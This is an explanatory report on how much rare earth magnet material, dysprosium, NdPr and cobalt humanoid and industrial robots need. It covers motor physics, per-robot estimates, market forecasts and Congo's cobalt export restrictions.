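# Rare earth magnets and critical metals as limits on the mass production of robots

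## What are rare earth magnets, and why do robots use them?

A rare earth magnet is a permanent magnet made from an alloy that contains one or more rare earth elements. A permanent magnet keeps its magnetic field without an electric current. The most common rare earth type, NdFeB, combines neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers use NdFeB magnets in electric cars, wind turbines, hard disk drives and most of the motors that move a humanoid robot's joints.

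The rare earths are 17 metals: the 15 lanthanides, which share a row of the periodic table, plus scandium and yttrium. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026), they are called rare because they seldom occur in deposits rich enough to mine. They are also hard to separate from one another because they are chemically similar. Four of them matter for the strongest magnets. Neodymium and praseodymium are classed by atomic weight as "light" rare earths and are usually sold together as NdPr. The other two, dysprosium and terbium, are classed as "heavy".

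Light and heavy rare earths do different jobs in a magnet. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, says NdPr makes up over 25 per cent of the weight of most NdFeB magnets and the heavy rare earths under 5 per cent. Most of the rest is iron, which supplies much of the magnetism. The neodymium keeps that magnetism pointing along one axis of the crystal, and the dysprosium or terbium keeps it aligned when the magnet gets hot.

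### How a magnet produces torque

A brushless motor has a fixed part, the stator, with coils of copper wire, and a turning part, the rotor, with magnets on or inside it. The magnets' field crosses a narrow air gap and passes through the coils. When current flows in the coils, the field pushes the wires sideways, and the opposite push on the magnets turns the rotor. To keep the rotor turning, the current has to move from coil to coil as the magnets go by. A sensor measures the rotor's angle and an electronic circuit, the inverter, switches the currents to match, as Binder explains in lecture slides from the Technical University of Darmstadt. The motor is called brushless because older motors did this switching with sliding carbon brushes.

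A motor's torque, or turning force, is proportional to the magnetic flux from its magnets multiplied by the current in its coils. Kirtley (2003) derives this in *Permanent Magnet "Brushless DC" Motors*, a set of MIT course notes, and shows that heating limits the current and the magnet limits the flux. The magnet limits the flux because, in the simplest layout, with magnets on the rotor's surface, the field in the air gap cannot exceed the magnet's remanence. Remanence is the magnetic field that stays in a material after the magnetising field is removed, measured in teslas (T). A modern magnet with a remanence of about 1.2 T gives about 1 T in the gap.

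The link to size comes from a standard formula, which Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026), in *Draft*, a paper on a robot design tool, use as the starting point for their own fits:

τ = 2πσr²ℓ

Here τ is the motor's torque, r and ℓ are the radius and length of the air gap, and σ is the sideways force on each square metre of rotor surface. That force is roughly the magnetic field in the gap (the magnetic loading) times the current per metre of circumference (the electric loading). *Effective Scaling of High-Fidelity Electric Motor Models for Electric Powertrain Design Optimization* (2023) identifies these two loadings as the main contributors to torque per unit of volume.

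For example, a rotor 3 cm in radius and 2 cm long, with a 1 T field in the gap and 20,000 amperes per metre of circumference, produces about 2.3 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. If the field drops to 0.4 T, the torque falls to 0.9 Nm. To restore it, the designer must make the rotor 2.5 times as large in volume, or run 2.5 times the current and remove about six times the heat, since heat in the copper rises with the square of the current. Better rotor layouts can partly compensate for weaker magnets, although strong magnets keep their basic advantage. Kirtley describes rotors in which iron wedges between the magnets concentrate the flux, so that the field in the gap exceeds the field in the magnets.

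A second figure, the maximum energy product, indicates how much magnet material a given field requires and is measured in kilojoules per cubic metre (kJ/m³). A magnet with twice the energy product can maintain the same field in the same gap with half the volume. For a magnet that resists demagnetisation well, the maximum energy product is close to the square of the remanence divided by 4μ₀, where μ₀ is a physical constant, so a small percentage gain in remanence raises it by about twice that percentage.

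The NdFeB figures below come from the manufacturer Advanced Magnets. The samarium-cobalt remanence is calculated from its energy product using the formula above. All other figures come from *On the potential of hard ferrite ceramics for permanent magnet technology* (Granados-Miralles and Jenuš, 2021), a review of ferrites, the cheap iron-oxide ceramics used in refrigerator magnets.

| Magnet | Remanence (T) | Maximum energy product (kJ/m³) |
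|---|---|---|
| NdFeB | 1.1–1.5 | 220–430 |
| Samarium-cobalt | about 1.0 or more | typically above 200 |
| Ferrite | below 0.48 | below 45 |

The ferrite entries are theoretical maximums that real ferrite magnets do not reach. NdFeB therefore has at least five times the energy product of ferrite, and the best grades have nearly ten times. Ferrite still made up 85 per cent of permanent magnet sales by weight in 2013, because it is cheap and most uses do not need a strong magnet. Samarium-cobalt is closer to NdFeB in energy product and withstands heat and corrosion better, but it costs more, and the IEA describes its market as mainly aerospace and defence.

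### Heat, coercivity and the heavy rare earths

When a motor works hard, the field from its coils partly opposes the field of its magnets. A magnet's coercivity is the strength of the opposing field that would reverse its magnetisation. In theory, the main crystal in an NdFeB magnet could withstand 7.6 T. *High coercivity permanent magnets without reliance on scarce elements*, a review from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, gives a figure of about 1.2 T for an ordinary magnet without dysprosium. The actual figure is lower because the magnet consists of tiny crystal grains with thin, iron-rich layers between them. Those layers are magnetic too, so a reversal can start there and spread.

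Heat makes a magnet easier to demagnetise because it weakens the tie between the magnetism and the crystal axis. The supplier Alliance, in *Heavy Rare Earth Free NdFeB Magnets Not Requiring an Export License* (2025), lists typical losses of 0.11 per cent of remanence and 0.60 per cent of coercivity for each degree Celsius. A magnet heated from 20 °C to 120 °C therefore loses about a tenth of its strength but well over half its resistance to demagnetisation. The lost strength returns when the magnet cools, provided the coercivity has stayed above the opposing field. If it has not, the magnetisation reverses in parts of the magnet, and the motor remains weaker after it cools.

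Dysprosium atoms replace some of the neodymium in the crystal and hold the magnetization more firmly to the crystal's axis. Dysprosium also collects in the layers between grains, where its magnetism opposes that of the iron and cancels part of it, leaving fewer places for a reversal to begin. Sepehri-Amin and colleagues cite a magnet with a coercivity of 3.4 T in which dysprosium makes up about a quarter of the rare earth atoms. But dysprosium also makes the magnet weaker, because its magnetism opposes that of the iron inside the grains too. Terbium works in the same way, and Alden puts its effect per gram at about 2.5 times that of dysprosium and its price at more than four times as much. Using terbium leaves more room in the magnet for NdPr, so manufacturers reserve terbium for motors that must be very strong and work at very high temperatures.

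A magnet's grade shows its strength and heat tolerance. In a grade such as N42SH, the number is the energy product in an older unit, equal to about 8 kJ/m³, and the closing letters give the heat rating. The ratings, from least to most heat-tolerant, are N (no closing letters), M, H, SH, UH, EH and AH. Standard N magnets work up to about 80 °C, H up to 120 °C, SH up to 150 °C, EH up to 200 °C and AH up to 220 °C or slightly more. The most heat-tolerant grades are weaker. Magnet Expert's *magnetic properties of neodymium magnets* lists a remanence of 1.43–1.48 T for N52, its strongest standard grade, while GME's *Properties of Sintered NdFeb Magnet* lists values between 1.03 and 1.22 T for EH and AH grades.

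The letters in a magnet's grade strictly denote coercivity, not temperature, according to e-magnets UK's *NdFeB Magnet Grades*, and the temperature a magnet can withstand also depends on its shape. The letters don't specify the magnet's exact composition either. Alliance marks some of its SH grades as conditionally free of heavy rare earths, so nobody can infer a magnet's dysprosium content from its grade with confidence.

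### From motor to joint

A motor alone turns too fast and with too little torque to drive a robot's knee. Robot builders therefore use an actuator, a unit that combines the motor with a gearbox, a sensor and control electronics. The actuator in *AGILOped* (2025), an open-source humanoid for research, is typical. It has a brushless motor, a 36:1 gearbox, a sensor that divides each motor turn into 65,536 steps, and a built-in controller. It delivers 18 Nm of torque continuously and 40 Nm at its peak.

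The gear ratio is the number of turns the motor makes for one turn of the joint. A ratio of 36 multiplies the motor's torque by 36, less friction, and divides its speed by 36. In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) simulated the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and found peak torques at the knee and hip of 103 Nm for fast walking, 109 Nm for climbing stairs and 139 Nm for jumping. The 2.3 Nm rotor from the earlier example would need a ratio of about 45 to produce the torque for fast walking.

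Gears can replace some of the torque a motor would otherwise have to supply, and therefore some of its magnet material. In the wheel-legged humanoid described in *X2-N* (2026), the hip and knee actuators reach 120 Nm through a gear ratio of 16, so each motor must supply about 7.5 Nm. A smaller actuator at the ankle reaches 20 Nm through a ratio of 36, so its motor must supply less than 0.6 Nm. Because the ankle has a higher ratio, the motor torques differ by a factor of more than thirteen, while the joint torques differ by a factor of six.

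Steep gearing makes a joint harder to move from the outside, because the rotor's effective inertia at the joint rises with the square of the gear ratio. Behind a 36 to 1 gearbox, a rotor resists a push on the limb as if it had 1,296 times its actual inertia, and friction in the gears adds to the resistance. A leg with steep gearing therefore lands stiffly and responds poorly to contact. Designers who want a springy, responsive leg use a quasi-direct drive instead, which has little gearing but needs a large motor with more magnet material.

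Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 114 actuators and found both approaches in wide use. They count 33 quasi-direct drives with ratios of 6 to 10, another 33 with intermediate gearing, and 48 with ratios of 50 to 161. (Use of the term varies, and *X2-N* applies "quasi-direct-drive" to ratios as high as 72.) In their fits, the gear ratio barely affects the weight of the whole actuator for a given joint torque. The gearbox seems to add back the weight saved on the motor, so a higher ratio can reduce the amount of magnet material without making the robot lighter.

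### Why a humanoid has so many motors

A robot normally has a separate motor for each powered axis of motion. A factory arm needs only about six because an object can move in only six ways: along three directions and around three axes. Six joints are therefore enough to bring a tool to any point within reach at any angle.

A humanoid has to do that with two arms while it balances on two legs. With three axes at each hip, one at each knee, two at each ankle, seven in each arm and three at the waist, it has 29, the same number as the model humanoid that Nguyen and colleagues generate. Hands can add many more. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) counts 110 independent movements in the human body, 68 of them in the fingers and toes. Builders leave most of those out, and the market research firm IDTechEx, in *Electrification and Robotics to Drive Future Rare Earth Magnet Demand*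 (2025), puts the average at 40 motors per humanoid, which together contain a few kilograms of magnet.

The same firm estimates that more than 95 per cent of those motors use rare earth magnets, compared with a much lower share in industrial robots. Weight explains much of the difference. A factory arm stands on a fixed base and draws power from the wall, so it can often use a heavier, cheaper motor without any problem. A humanoid has to carry all its motors and the battery that powers them. Actuators make up a median of 54 per cent of a humanoid's mass in the data of Nguyen and colleagues, and a heavier motor at the elbow adds to the load on the shoulder, the waist and both legs.

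### Holding still

Joints also spend much of their time pushing without moving. A robot that stands with bent knees, or holds a box at arm's length, needs steady torque at zero speed. Its motors then do no mechanical work, so all the electrical power they draw turns into heat.

A motor with permanent magnets still needs current in its coils to hold a joint in place, unless a brake or friction in the gears takes the load. The torque depends on the product of this current and the magnetic field, which the magnets supply without using energy. Doubling the field with stronger magnets halves the current needed for the same torque and cuts the heat to a quarter. A motor without magnets also needs current to create the field for as long as the joint holds. Alden regards this as the main reason why such motors suit cars better than robots, since a car's motor seldom has to hold a position. In a robot,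 the extra current drains the battery and warms a motor that has no motion to help cool it.

### Enough for the world, or enough for one country

Robots don't strictly need rare earth magnets, but there is a strong case for using them to save weight, reduce heat and extend battery life. The supply of their metals could limit the number of robots in two ways. The world's mines, refineries and magnet factories might not supply enough for robots on top of cars, wind turbines and everything else. Manufacturers in a particular country might also be unable to get the metal, because China refines about nine tenths of it.

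Manufacturers can run short of magnets even when world supply is sufficient. World supply of magnet rare earths had outpaced demand for a decade when China introduced export controls in April 2025. The IEA reports that some carmakers outside China then had to cut production or close plants for a time because they could not get magnets. Removing trade restrictions would not guarantee enough supply for robots, however. Alden expects that even manufacturers in China would struggle to meet their needs from existing capacity under the most aggressive forecasts of robot production.

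## How much rare earth metal does one robot contain?

Published estimates put 2 to 4.5 kg of NdFeB magnet in a humanoid robot, containing roughly 0.6 to 1.3 kg of NdPr and a few tens of grams of dysprosium. The NdPr figure is probably right to within a factor of about two. The dysprosium figure is much less certain because it depends on magnet grades that robot makers don't disclose. Nobody appears to have published magnet weights from a disassembled humanoid.

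### Where the estimates come from

Alden's range of 2 to 4.5 kg summarizes other people's estimates, mostly from firms that follow the magnet trade. Argus' *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*, a mid-2025 article, gives 2 to 4 kg for a robot with more than 40 servo motors and credits its forecasts to unnamed market participants. By February 2026 Argus was citing "industry estimates" of 3.5 to 4 kg. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*, a 2026 market research note, gives about 4 kg for an advanced humanoid, "depending on degrees of freedom" (the number of independent movements the robot can make). None of these articles includes a parts list.

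The data firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) uses a lower figure, 2.55 kg, in the demand model described in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026). But that figure covers "humanoid and high-end robots" together, and humanoids are probably a minority of them. SMM gives a magnet weight for each class of service robot (55 g for a robot vacuum cleaner, 355 g for a commercial robot such as a delivery machine), the share of each class, and a total of 1,983 t for 2026. These figures imply about 18 million service robots, of which some 220,000 are in the humanoid and high-end class. Unitree, which SMM describes as the pioneer of mass production, made 5,500 robots in 2025. Even the 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids that Argus's contacts forecast for 2026 would make up less than half of the class.

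The figure for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, comes from a more careful source, a 2026 commentary by Ku and colleagues in the journal *Chem Circularity*. It estimates the critical materials in the motors, batteries, electronics and frames of humanoids, four-legged robots and drones. According to Nandi (2026), in a summary of the commentary titled *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing*, Optimus "reportedly" contains up to 3.5 kg of magnet, which suggests that this number too came from elsewhere. The commentary also puts the NdPr needed for a million humanoids at about 1,000 t, or 1 kg each. In Alden's calculation, NdPr makes up about 28 per cent of the magnet, so 3.5 kg of magnet contains almost exactly 1 kg of NdPr, and the two figures may well be the same estimate expressed in two ways.

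Capolingua's *Rise of the machines* reports that in 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated 0.9 kg of NdPr per humanoid. That corresponds to about 3.2 kg of magnet. So the estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts in a small market read one another's work and may be repeating the same few numbers.

Outsiders have little published data from which to estimate a robot's rare earth content. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) describes Optimus as the only humanoid whose complete set of actuators is public, and the details it lists are torque, force and mass. Other Western makers have published only a few joint torques between them, and the largest programmes have published none. Details about magnets are even scarcer. In June 2026, Pangoo Power and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences unveiled a motor with a specially developed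 magnet material. They gave the motor's power and torque per kilogram but, as Adamas Intelligence noted, not the magnet's grade or its dysprosium or terbium content.

### A check from the size of the motors

The dimensions of a joint motor provide a rough check on the estimates. In many robot motors, the magnets form a thin ring on the rotor. *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton with High Backdrivability* (2020) describes a powered hip brace whose motor magnets are 1 mm thick.

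The rotor in the earlier torque example is 3 cm in radius and 2 cm long. A complete ring of magnets 1 mm thick around it has a volume of about 2π × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 3.8 cm³. At 7.5 g/cm³, the minimum density in Alliance's grade list, the ring weighs 28 g. A ring 3 mm thick weighs 85 g. Optimus has 28 joint actuators in its body, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If each used a motor like this, together they would hold between 0.8 and 2.4 kg of magnet.

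To reach 4.5 kg, those 28 joints would need an average of 160 g of magnet each, which is a lot for a small actuator. The complete motor in *Design and Control of a Quasi-Direct Drive Soft Exoskeleton* (2019) weighs 274 g, including its copper and iron, and delivers 2 Nm continuously. The actuator in *Magnecko* (2025), a four-legged climbing robot, weighs 510 g with its gearbox and reaches 40 Nm at its peak. Neither could easily hold 160 g of magnet. The leg actuator in *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (2025) has more room. It weighs about 920 g and has a gear ratio of only 6.

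This rough check supports 2 kg as a realistic figure for a humanoid with modest motors and suggests that a robot needs large motors in nearly every joint to reach 4.5 kg. Alden explains the range similarly, placing robots with high gear ratios at the low end and robots with quasi-direct drives at the high end. Many robots combine the two. Typical gear ratios are 5 to 10 in the legs and 50 to 160 in the arms, according to humanoid.guide, and a robot with those ratios should fall in the middle of the range.

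The number of joints is a less reliable guide to magnet use. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* predicts that magnet use per robot will grow as humanoids gain degrees of freedom. They have averaged 30 to 40 so far, and the report expects this to rise towards 78, its count of the joints in a human body. Atlas, the humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, already has 56. But many of the extra degrees of freedom are in the hands, where the motors are tiny. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its latest hands. If each hand actuator held 5 g of magnet (an assumption for illustration), all 50 would add only 0.25 kg.

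Magnet mass should increase much less than the number of motors suggests. Four kilograms spread over 35 motors is about 114 g per motor, and scaling at that rate would give nearly 9 kg for 78 motors. Adamas is right that more joints mean more magnets, and it also points out that robots may come with several interchangeable grippers, each with its own motors.

### From magnet to metal

Alden converts kilograms of magnet into kilograms of rare earths using a table from a 2022 US Department of Energy report. According to the table, a kilogram of H-grade magnet requires 28 g of dysprosium and 272 g of NdPr, while a kilogram of SH-grade requires 42 g and 258 g. The total is 300 g for both grades because dysprosium replaces NdPr in the crystal.

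Manufacturers can reach the same grade with less dysprosium by grain-boundary diffusion, which places the metal only at the edges of the magnet's crystals. The department's report says this often cuts the dysprosium by half or more. Alden therefore halves the figures in the table and lets NdPr make up the difference. H grade then contains 14 g of dysprosium and 286 g of NdPr per kilogram, and SH grade 21 g and 279 g. An even split between the two grades gives:

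Dysprosium: (14 + 21) / 2 = 17.5 g per kg of magnet

NdPr: (286 + 279) / 2 = 282.5 g per kg of magnet

A robot with 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets would contain 35 to 79 g of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kg of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr). Terbium can replace the dysprosium, and only 14 to 32 g would be needed because one gram of terbium replaces about 2.5 g of dysprosium.

The table below shows how the result changes with the assumed grade. The figures for M, the grade below H, and UH, the grade above SH, are extrapolated by assuming that each step up in grade adds 14 g of dysprosium per kilogram before halving, as the step from H to SH does.

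| Assumed magnets | Dysprosium per kg of magnet | Dysprosium per robot | NdPr per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half M, half H (one step down) | 10.5 g | 21–47 g | 0.58–1.30 kg |
| All H | 14 g | 28–63 g | 0.57–1.29 kg |
| Half H, half SH (Alden's assumption) | 17.5 g | 35–79 g | 0.57–1.27 kg |
| All SH | 21 g | 42–95 g | 0.56–1.26 kg |
| Half SH, half UH (one step up) | 24.5 g | 49–110 g | 0.55–1.24 kg |
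| Half H, half SH, without grain-boundary diffusion | 35 g | 70–158 g | 0.53–1.19 kg |

In this table, a shift of one step changes the dysprosium content by 40 per cent and the NdPr content by less than 3 per cent. Alden allows for a change in dysprosium of up to 50 per cent. Nearly all the uncertainty about NdPr therefore comes from the weight of magnet in a robot, whereas the grade and manufacturing method matter as much as the weight for dysprosium.

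Alden inferred the magnet grades. Kollmorgen sells motors for robot joints and other uses, with copper coils that can reach 155 °C. The magnets run cooler than the coils, so H and SH grades, rated for 120 °C and 150 °C, are reasonable guesses. But 155 °C is the limit for the coils, and nobody has shown that magnets in working humanoids get close to it. If they stay well below 120 °C, designers could choose a lower grade. However, humanoid.guide describes heat as the main constraint on sealed robot joints and cites indirect evidence that Optimus's actuators run at their thermal limit.

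Some robots may contain no dysprosium. Alliance's 2025 list marks three H grades, N30H, N33H and N35H, as free of heavy rare earths and exempt from Chinese export licences, although the Department of Energy's table assigns 28 g of dysprosium per kilogram to H grade. These magnets are weaker, however. N35H has a remanence of 1.17 to 1.22 T, about a fifth less than N52SH, the strongest SH grade on the list. Alliance's conditionally free SH grades, N42SH and N44SH, are the two weakest in that class. A designer who wants the smallest possible motor therefore still has a reason to buy magnets containing dysprosium or terbium.

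A humanoid robot with 3.25 kg of NdFeB magnet, the middle of Alden's range, contains more than twice as much magnet as the average electric car but slightly less heavy rare earth (about 57 g, compared with about 68 g). Alden calculates that the car contains 1.4 kg of magnet, but of EH or AH grade, in which heavy rare earths make up 4.25 to 5.5 per cent of the weight even after grain-boundary diffusion.

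### Do the market forecasts fit?

Another way to check the weight per robot is to divide forecast magnet demand by the forecast number of robots. In its mid-2025 article, Argus forecasts 890,000 humanoids in 2030 and magnet demand of around 3,200 t. That implies 3.6 kg of magnets per robot, near the top of Argus's range of 2 to 4 kg. At 2 kg each, the same robots would need only about 1,800 t.

The article also puts demand "currently" below 35 t and output in 2026 at 50,000 to 100,000 robots. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.35 to 0.7 kg per robot, far below every other estimate, most likely because the two figures refer to different years. At 2 to 4 kg each, 35 t is enough for about 9,000 to 17,500 robots. That is plausible for 2025, when Unitree alone made 5,500, so the 35 t figure is no reason to lower the estimate per robot.

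The output forecast for 2026 is more doubtful. Adamas Intelligence wrote in spring 2026 that production was moving from pilot scale to the low tens of thousands of units a year by 2026–2027. If Adamas's figure is closer to the truth, Argus's contacts overestimated how many robots would be built. That error would distort a forecast of total demand but would not affect the amount of magnet in each robot.

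### Factory robots

The main published figure for industrial robots, the arms that weld, lift and assemble in factories, is much higher and much harder to believe. SMM's model uses an average of 20 kg of NdFeB magnet per robot. It puts total consumption at 16,783 t in 2025 and forecasts 18,312 t in 2026, when SMM expects China to produce 868,200 industrial robots, 15 per cent more than in 2025.

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. The forecast growth implies that China made about 755,000 industrial robots in 2025, so that year's total equals 22 kg per robot. The 2026 total equals 21 kg per robot. At exactly 20 kg, the 2026 total would be 17,364 t, about 950 t less than SMM's figure. That 5 per cent mismatch is small for a market model, and the fall from 22 to 21 kg matches SMM's account of manufacturers redesigning motors to use less NdFeB.

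The bigger problem is that the 20 kg per robot implied by SMM's totals seems too high. A typical factory arm has six main motors, so each would need more than 3 kg of magnet on average, even though some of them only turn a wrist. Alden puts the magnet in a battery-electric car's motor at 1.8 kg, and that motor has to move a vehicle weighing well over a tonne. Six car motors would contain 10.8 kg, about half of SMM's implied figure for one robot.

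Not all factory robots rely on NdFeB, either. *Materials of Individual Parts of the Robot*, a page from one factory robot's manual, lists "Samarium Cobalt (or Neodymium)" for its motors and brakes. An arm can therefore contain magnets outside its motors, but those in the brakes are unlikely to account for the missing 10 kg.

SMM's 20 kg may include more than the magnets inside finished arms, such as motors in the equipment around the robot or material lost when manufacturers cut magnets to shape. SMM says it based its figures on public information, conversations with people in the market and its own model, but it doesn't break down the 20 kg.

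The number of robots produced doesn't explain the 16,783 t total either. China made 755,000 industrial robots in 2025. If each contained 10.8 kg of magnets, a generous figure for an average arm, together they would contain about 8,200 t, roughly half the total. The true amount is probably lower.

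## Which other metals do robots need, and is cobalt a limit?

A humanoid robot also needs aluminium for its frame and copper for its motor windings and wiring. Its battery needs lithium and graphite, and often nickel and cobalt. Cobalt has the least secure supply of these materials. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt and has repeatedly banned or capped exports since February 2025. Cobalt is still unlikely to limit the number of robots, because battery makers already sell large numbers of cells without it.

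### Eighteen materials in four kinds of machine

Ku and colleagues, whose commentary includes the magnet figure for Optimus, looked beyond magnets and covered 18 critical materials in four kinds of machine, counting small and large drones separately. For each machine, they added up the amounts in its parts, then scaled the total up to a year's production.

Motors raised the greatest concern. According to Nandi, the 1,000 t of NdPr in a million humanoids a year would equal about 20 per cent of current US use. That share is high partly because the United States uses little NdPr. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* puts worldwide sales in 2024 at 87,000 t, and 1,000 t is just over 1 per cent of that.

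Lithium demand would rise by a few percentage points at the same output. This increase, too, is probably a share of US use, because the share of world production would be far smaller. Ryan Castilloux of Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global (2026) that 10 billion humanoids would need more than ten times current world lithium production. A million robots would need a ten-thousandth of that, or roughly 0.1 per cent of world production.

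Whether cobalt is a limit depends on the type of battery. Ku and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because battery makers have commercial reasons to use less cobalt. Carbon fibre could run short, but designers can build light frames from aluminium, which is abundant. Electronics pose the smallest risk because each robot contains only tiny amounts of metals such as germanium and ruthenium. However, the supply of tantalum, which is used in capacitors, could tighten in the longer term.

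Ku and colleagues conclude that the risks are largely manageable over the next decade if companies and governments act now. They recommend, among other things, that robot makers build on the supply chains that already serve other industries. Nikolic, in *The next commodity battleground*, an analysis for the consultancy CRU, projects up to 100 million humanoids a year by 2040 and 400 million by 2050. Ku and colleagues' conclusion is reassuring for production in the millions, but a shortage that is manageable at one million robots a year may not be at 100 million.

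### The metals in one humanoid

The aluminium and copper ranges in the table below are estimates from Nikolic. The other amounts are estimates from the bank Morgan Stanley, whose analyst Anand (2025) listed them in the podcast *Humanoids’ Insatiable Hunger for Minerals*. Capolingua quotes slightly lower figures from the bank for nickel and cobalt. The last column shows the bank's forecast of extra demand from humanoids, as reported in InvestMETS's *Robots join critical minerals queue*.

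| Material | Amount per humanoid | Extra demand, as a share of all 2030 demand |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 17–25 kg | not given |
| Copper | 4–8 kg | 5% |
| Graphite | 3 kg | 5% |
| Lithium | 2 kg | 20% |
| Nickel | 1.4–1.5 kg | 10% |
| Cobalt | 0.18–0.2 kg | 15% |

The forecast shares seem to describe the middle of the century. Measured against 2025 demand, the copper and cobalt figures each correspond to just over 200 million humanoids a year. The bank forecasts that extra NdPr demand will reach 167 per cent of 2030 demand by 2050, about eleven times the share for cobalt.

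### Where cobalt enters a robot

If a robot contains cobalt, most of it is in the battery. A lithium-ion cell moves lithium between two electrodes, usually a graphite anode and a metal-oxide cathode. In many cathodes the lithium sits between layers of nickel, manganese and cobalt oxide, and the cobalt helps keep those layers stable. Phone batteries often use a cathode of lithium cobalt oxide, which contains much more cobalt. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) puts cobalt demand in 2025 at 276,000 t, of which electric vehicles accounted for 113,000 t and portable electronics 93,000 t.

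Motors can contain cobalt too. Some manufacturers add a little to NdFeB magnets so that they keep their magnetism at higher temperatures. If cobalt made up 1 per cent of the magnets' weight (an illustrative assumption), the 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets in a humanoid would contain 20 to 45 g. If the magnets were instead SmCo₅, the simplest type of samarium-cobalt magnet, 3 kg would contain about 2 kg of cobalt, roughly ten times Morgan Stanley's figure for a whole robot.

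Cobalt could also be used in the motors' iron cores. Alloys of roughly half iron and half cobalt carry more magnetic flux than ordinary motor steel, so they allow a smaller core. They are expensive and used mainly in aircraft. A robot with just 1 kg of such an alloy would probably have more cobalt in its motors than in its battery.

### How much cobalt would the batteries take?

Basic chemistry gives a good estimate of the cobalt in a battery. Delivering one kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 million joules, at a typical cell voltage of 3.7 V takes 3.6 million / 3.7 = 973,000 coulombs of charge. A mole of lithium ions carries 96,485 coulombs, so about 10.1 moles of lithium must move. Only about two thirds of the lithium in these cathodes can move without damaging them, so each kWh needs about 15.1 moles of cathode material.

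In a nickel-rich cathode with eight parts nickel to one part manganese and one part cobalt, each mole of material contains a tenth of a mole of cobalt. Cobalt weighs 58.9 g per mole, which gives:

15.1 × 0.1 × 58.9 = 89 g of cobalt per kWh

Morgan Stanley's figures of 1.4 kg of nickel and 180 g of cobalt fit this calculation closely. The same cathode contains about 710 g of nickel per kWh, so both amounts correspond to a 2 kWh battery. The bank appears to have assumed a nickel-rich battery of about that size.

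The next table applies the method to batteries of 2 to 3 kWh. The percentages are the batteries' cobalt as a share of world mine output in 2025, which *Cobalt*, a US Geological Survey summary (Ewing, 2026), estimates at 310,000 t.

| Cathode | Cobalt per robot | 10 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel-rich (8:1:1) | 180–270 g | 1,800–2,700 t (0.6–0.9%) | 180,000–270,000 t (57–86%) |
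| Older nickel type (6:2:2) | 360–530 g | 3,600–5,300 t (1.1–1.7%) | 360,000–530,000 t (115–172%) |
| Lithium cobalt oxide | 1.8–2.7 kg | 18,000–27,000 t (6–9%) | 1.8–2.7 million t (6–9 times output) |
| Lithium iron phosphate | none | none | none |

Ten million robots a year with nickel-rich batteries would therefore need less than 1 per cent of the cobalt mined worldwide. The Foundation for American Innovation calculates that the same number of robots would need about a tenth of the world's NdPr.

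A billion robots would seriously strain cobalt supply only if manufacturers built them all within a few years. Nikolic assumes that a humanoid lasts seven years on average, so keeping a billion in service would mean building about 143 million a year. With nickel-rich batteries, these would take 25,000 to 38,000 t of cobalt a year before any recycling, or 8 to 12 per cent of 2025 output. Ewing puts world cobalt reserves at 12 million t, and a billion nickel-rich batteries would use about 2 per cent of that.

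The cost of cobalt wouldn't hold robot makers back either. At $21 a pound, the average US price Ewing gives for 2025, the cobalt in a nickel-rich battery costs about $8 to $12. Nikolic assumes a price of $20,000 for the whole robot, so cobalt could cost several times as much and still be a small part of the robot's price.

### Congo's export limits and China's refineries

Mining companies rarely mine cobalt alone. In Congo they get it along with copper, typically one tonne of cobalt for every ten of copper, and in Indonesia, the second-largest producer, along with nickel. Output therefore depends on the markets for copper and nickel as much as on demand for cobalt. By early 2025 this had created such a surplus that the price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export, had fallen to $5.60 a pound, at or below the cost of production.

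Congo banned all cobalt exports on 22 February 2025 to push the price back up. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 t for the rest of 2025 and up to 96,600 t a year in 2026 and 2027, including a strategic quota of 9,600 t that the regulator controls. The annual limit is about two fifths of the 230,000 t that Ewing estimates Congo mined in 2025. No cobalt left under the quotas until 2026 because of delays in testing and paperwork. The Cobalt Institute reports that cobalt hydroxide prices rose by more than 300 per cent during 2025, although Congo's mines produced almost as much as the year before. Companies stored the cobalt they couldn't ship.

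Congo's cobalt exports stayed low in the first half of 2026, at 41,100 t, 59 per cent less than in the first half of 2024 (Shanghai Metals Market, *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers*, 2026). At the end of June the regulator took back companies' unused export rights and moved them to its strategic quota (Reuters, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026). The government also banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, the less processed products, to force companies to refine more in Congo (Reuters, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*, 2026).

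On 30 November 2026 Congo suspended all cobalt exports again. ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026) reports that the suspension covers every kind of mine and has no end date. The regulator plans to review it after four months. Congo again gave low prices as its reason. The price of cobalt hydroxide had fallen by almost half since April, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). It fell even though Congo, the main supplier, had exported only 61,441 t in the first nine months of the year, down from more than 145,000 t in the same months of 2024. This suggests that buyers had stocks, other sources or ways to use less.

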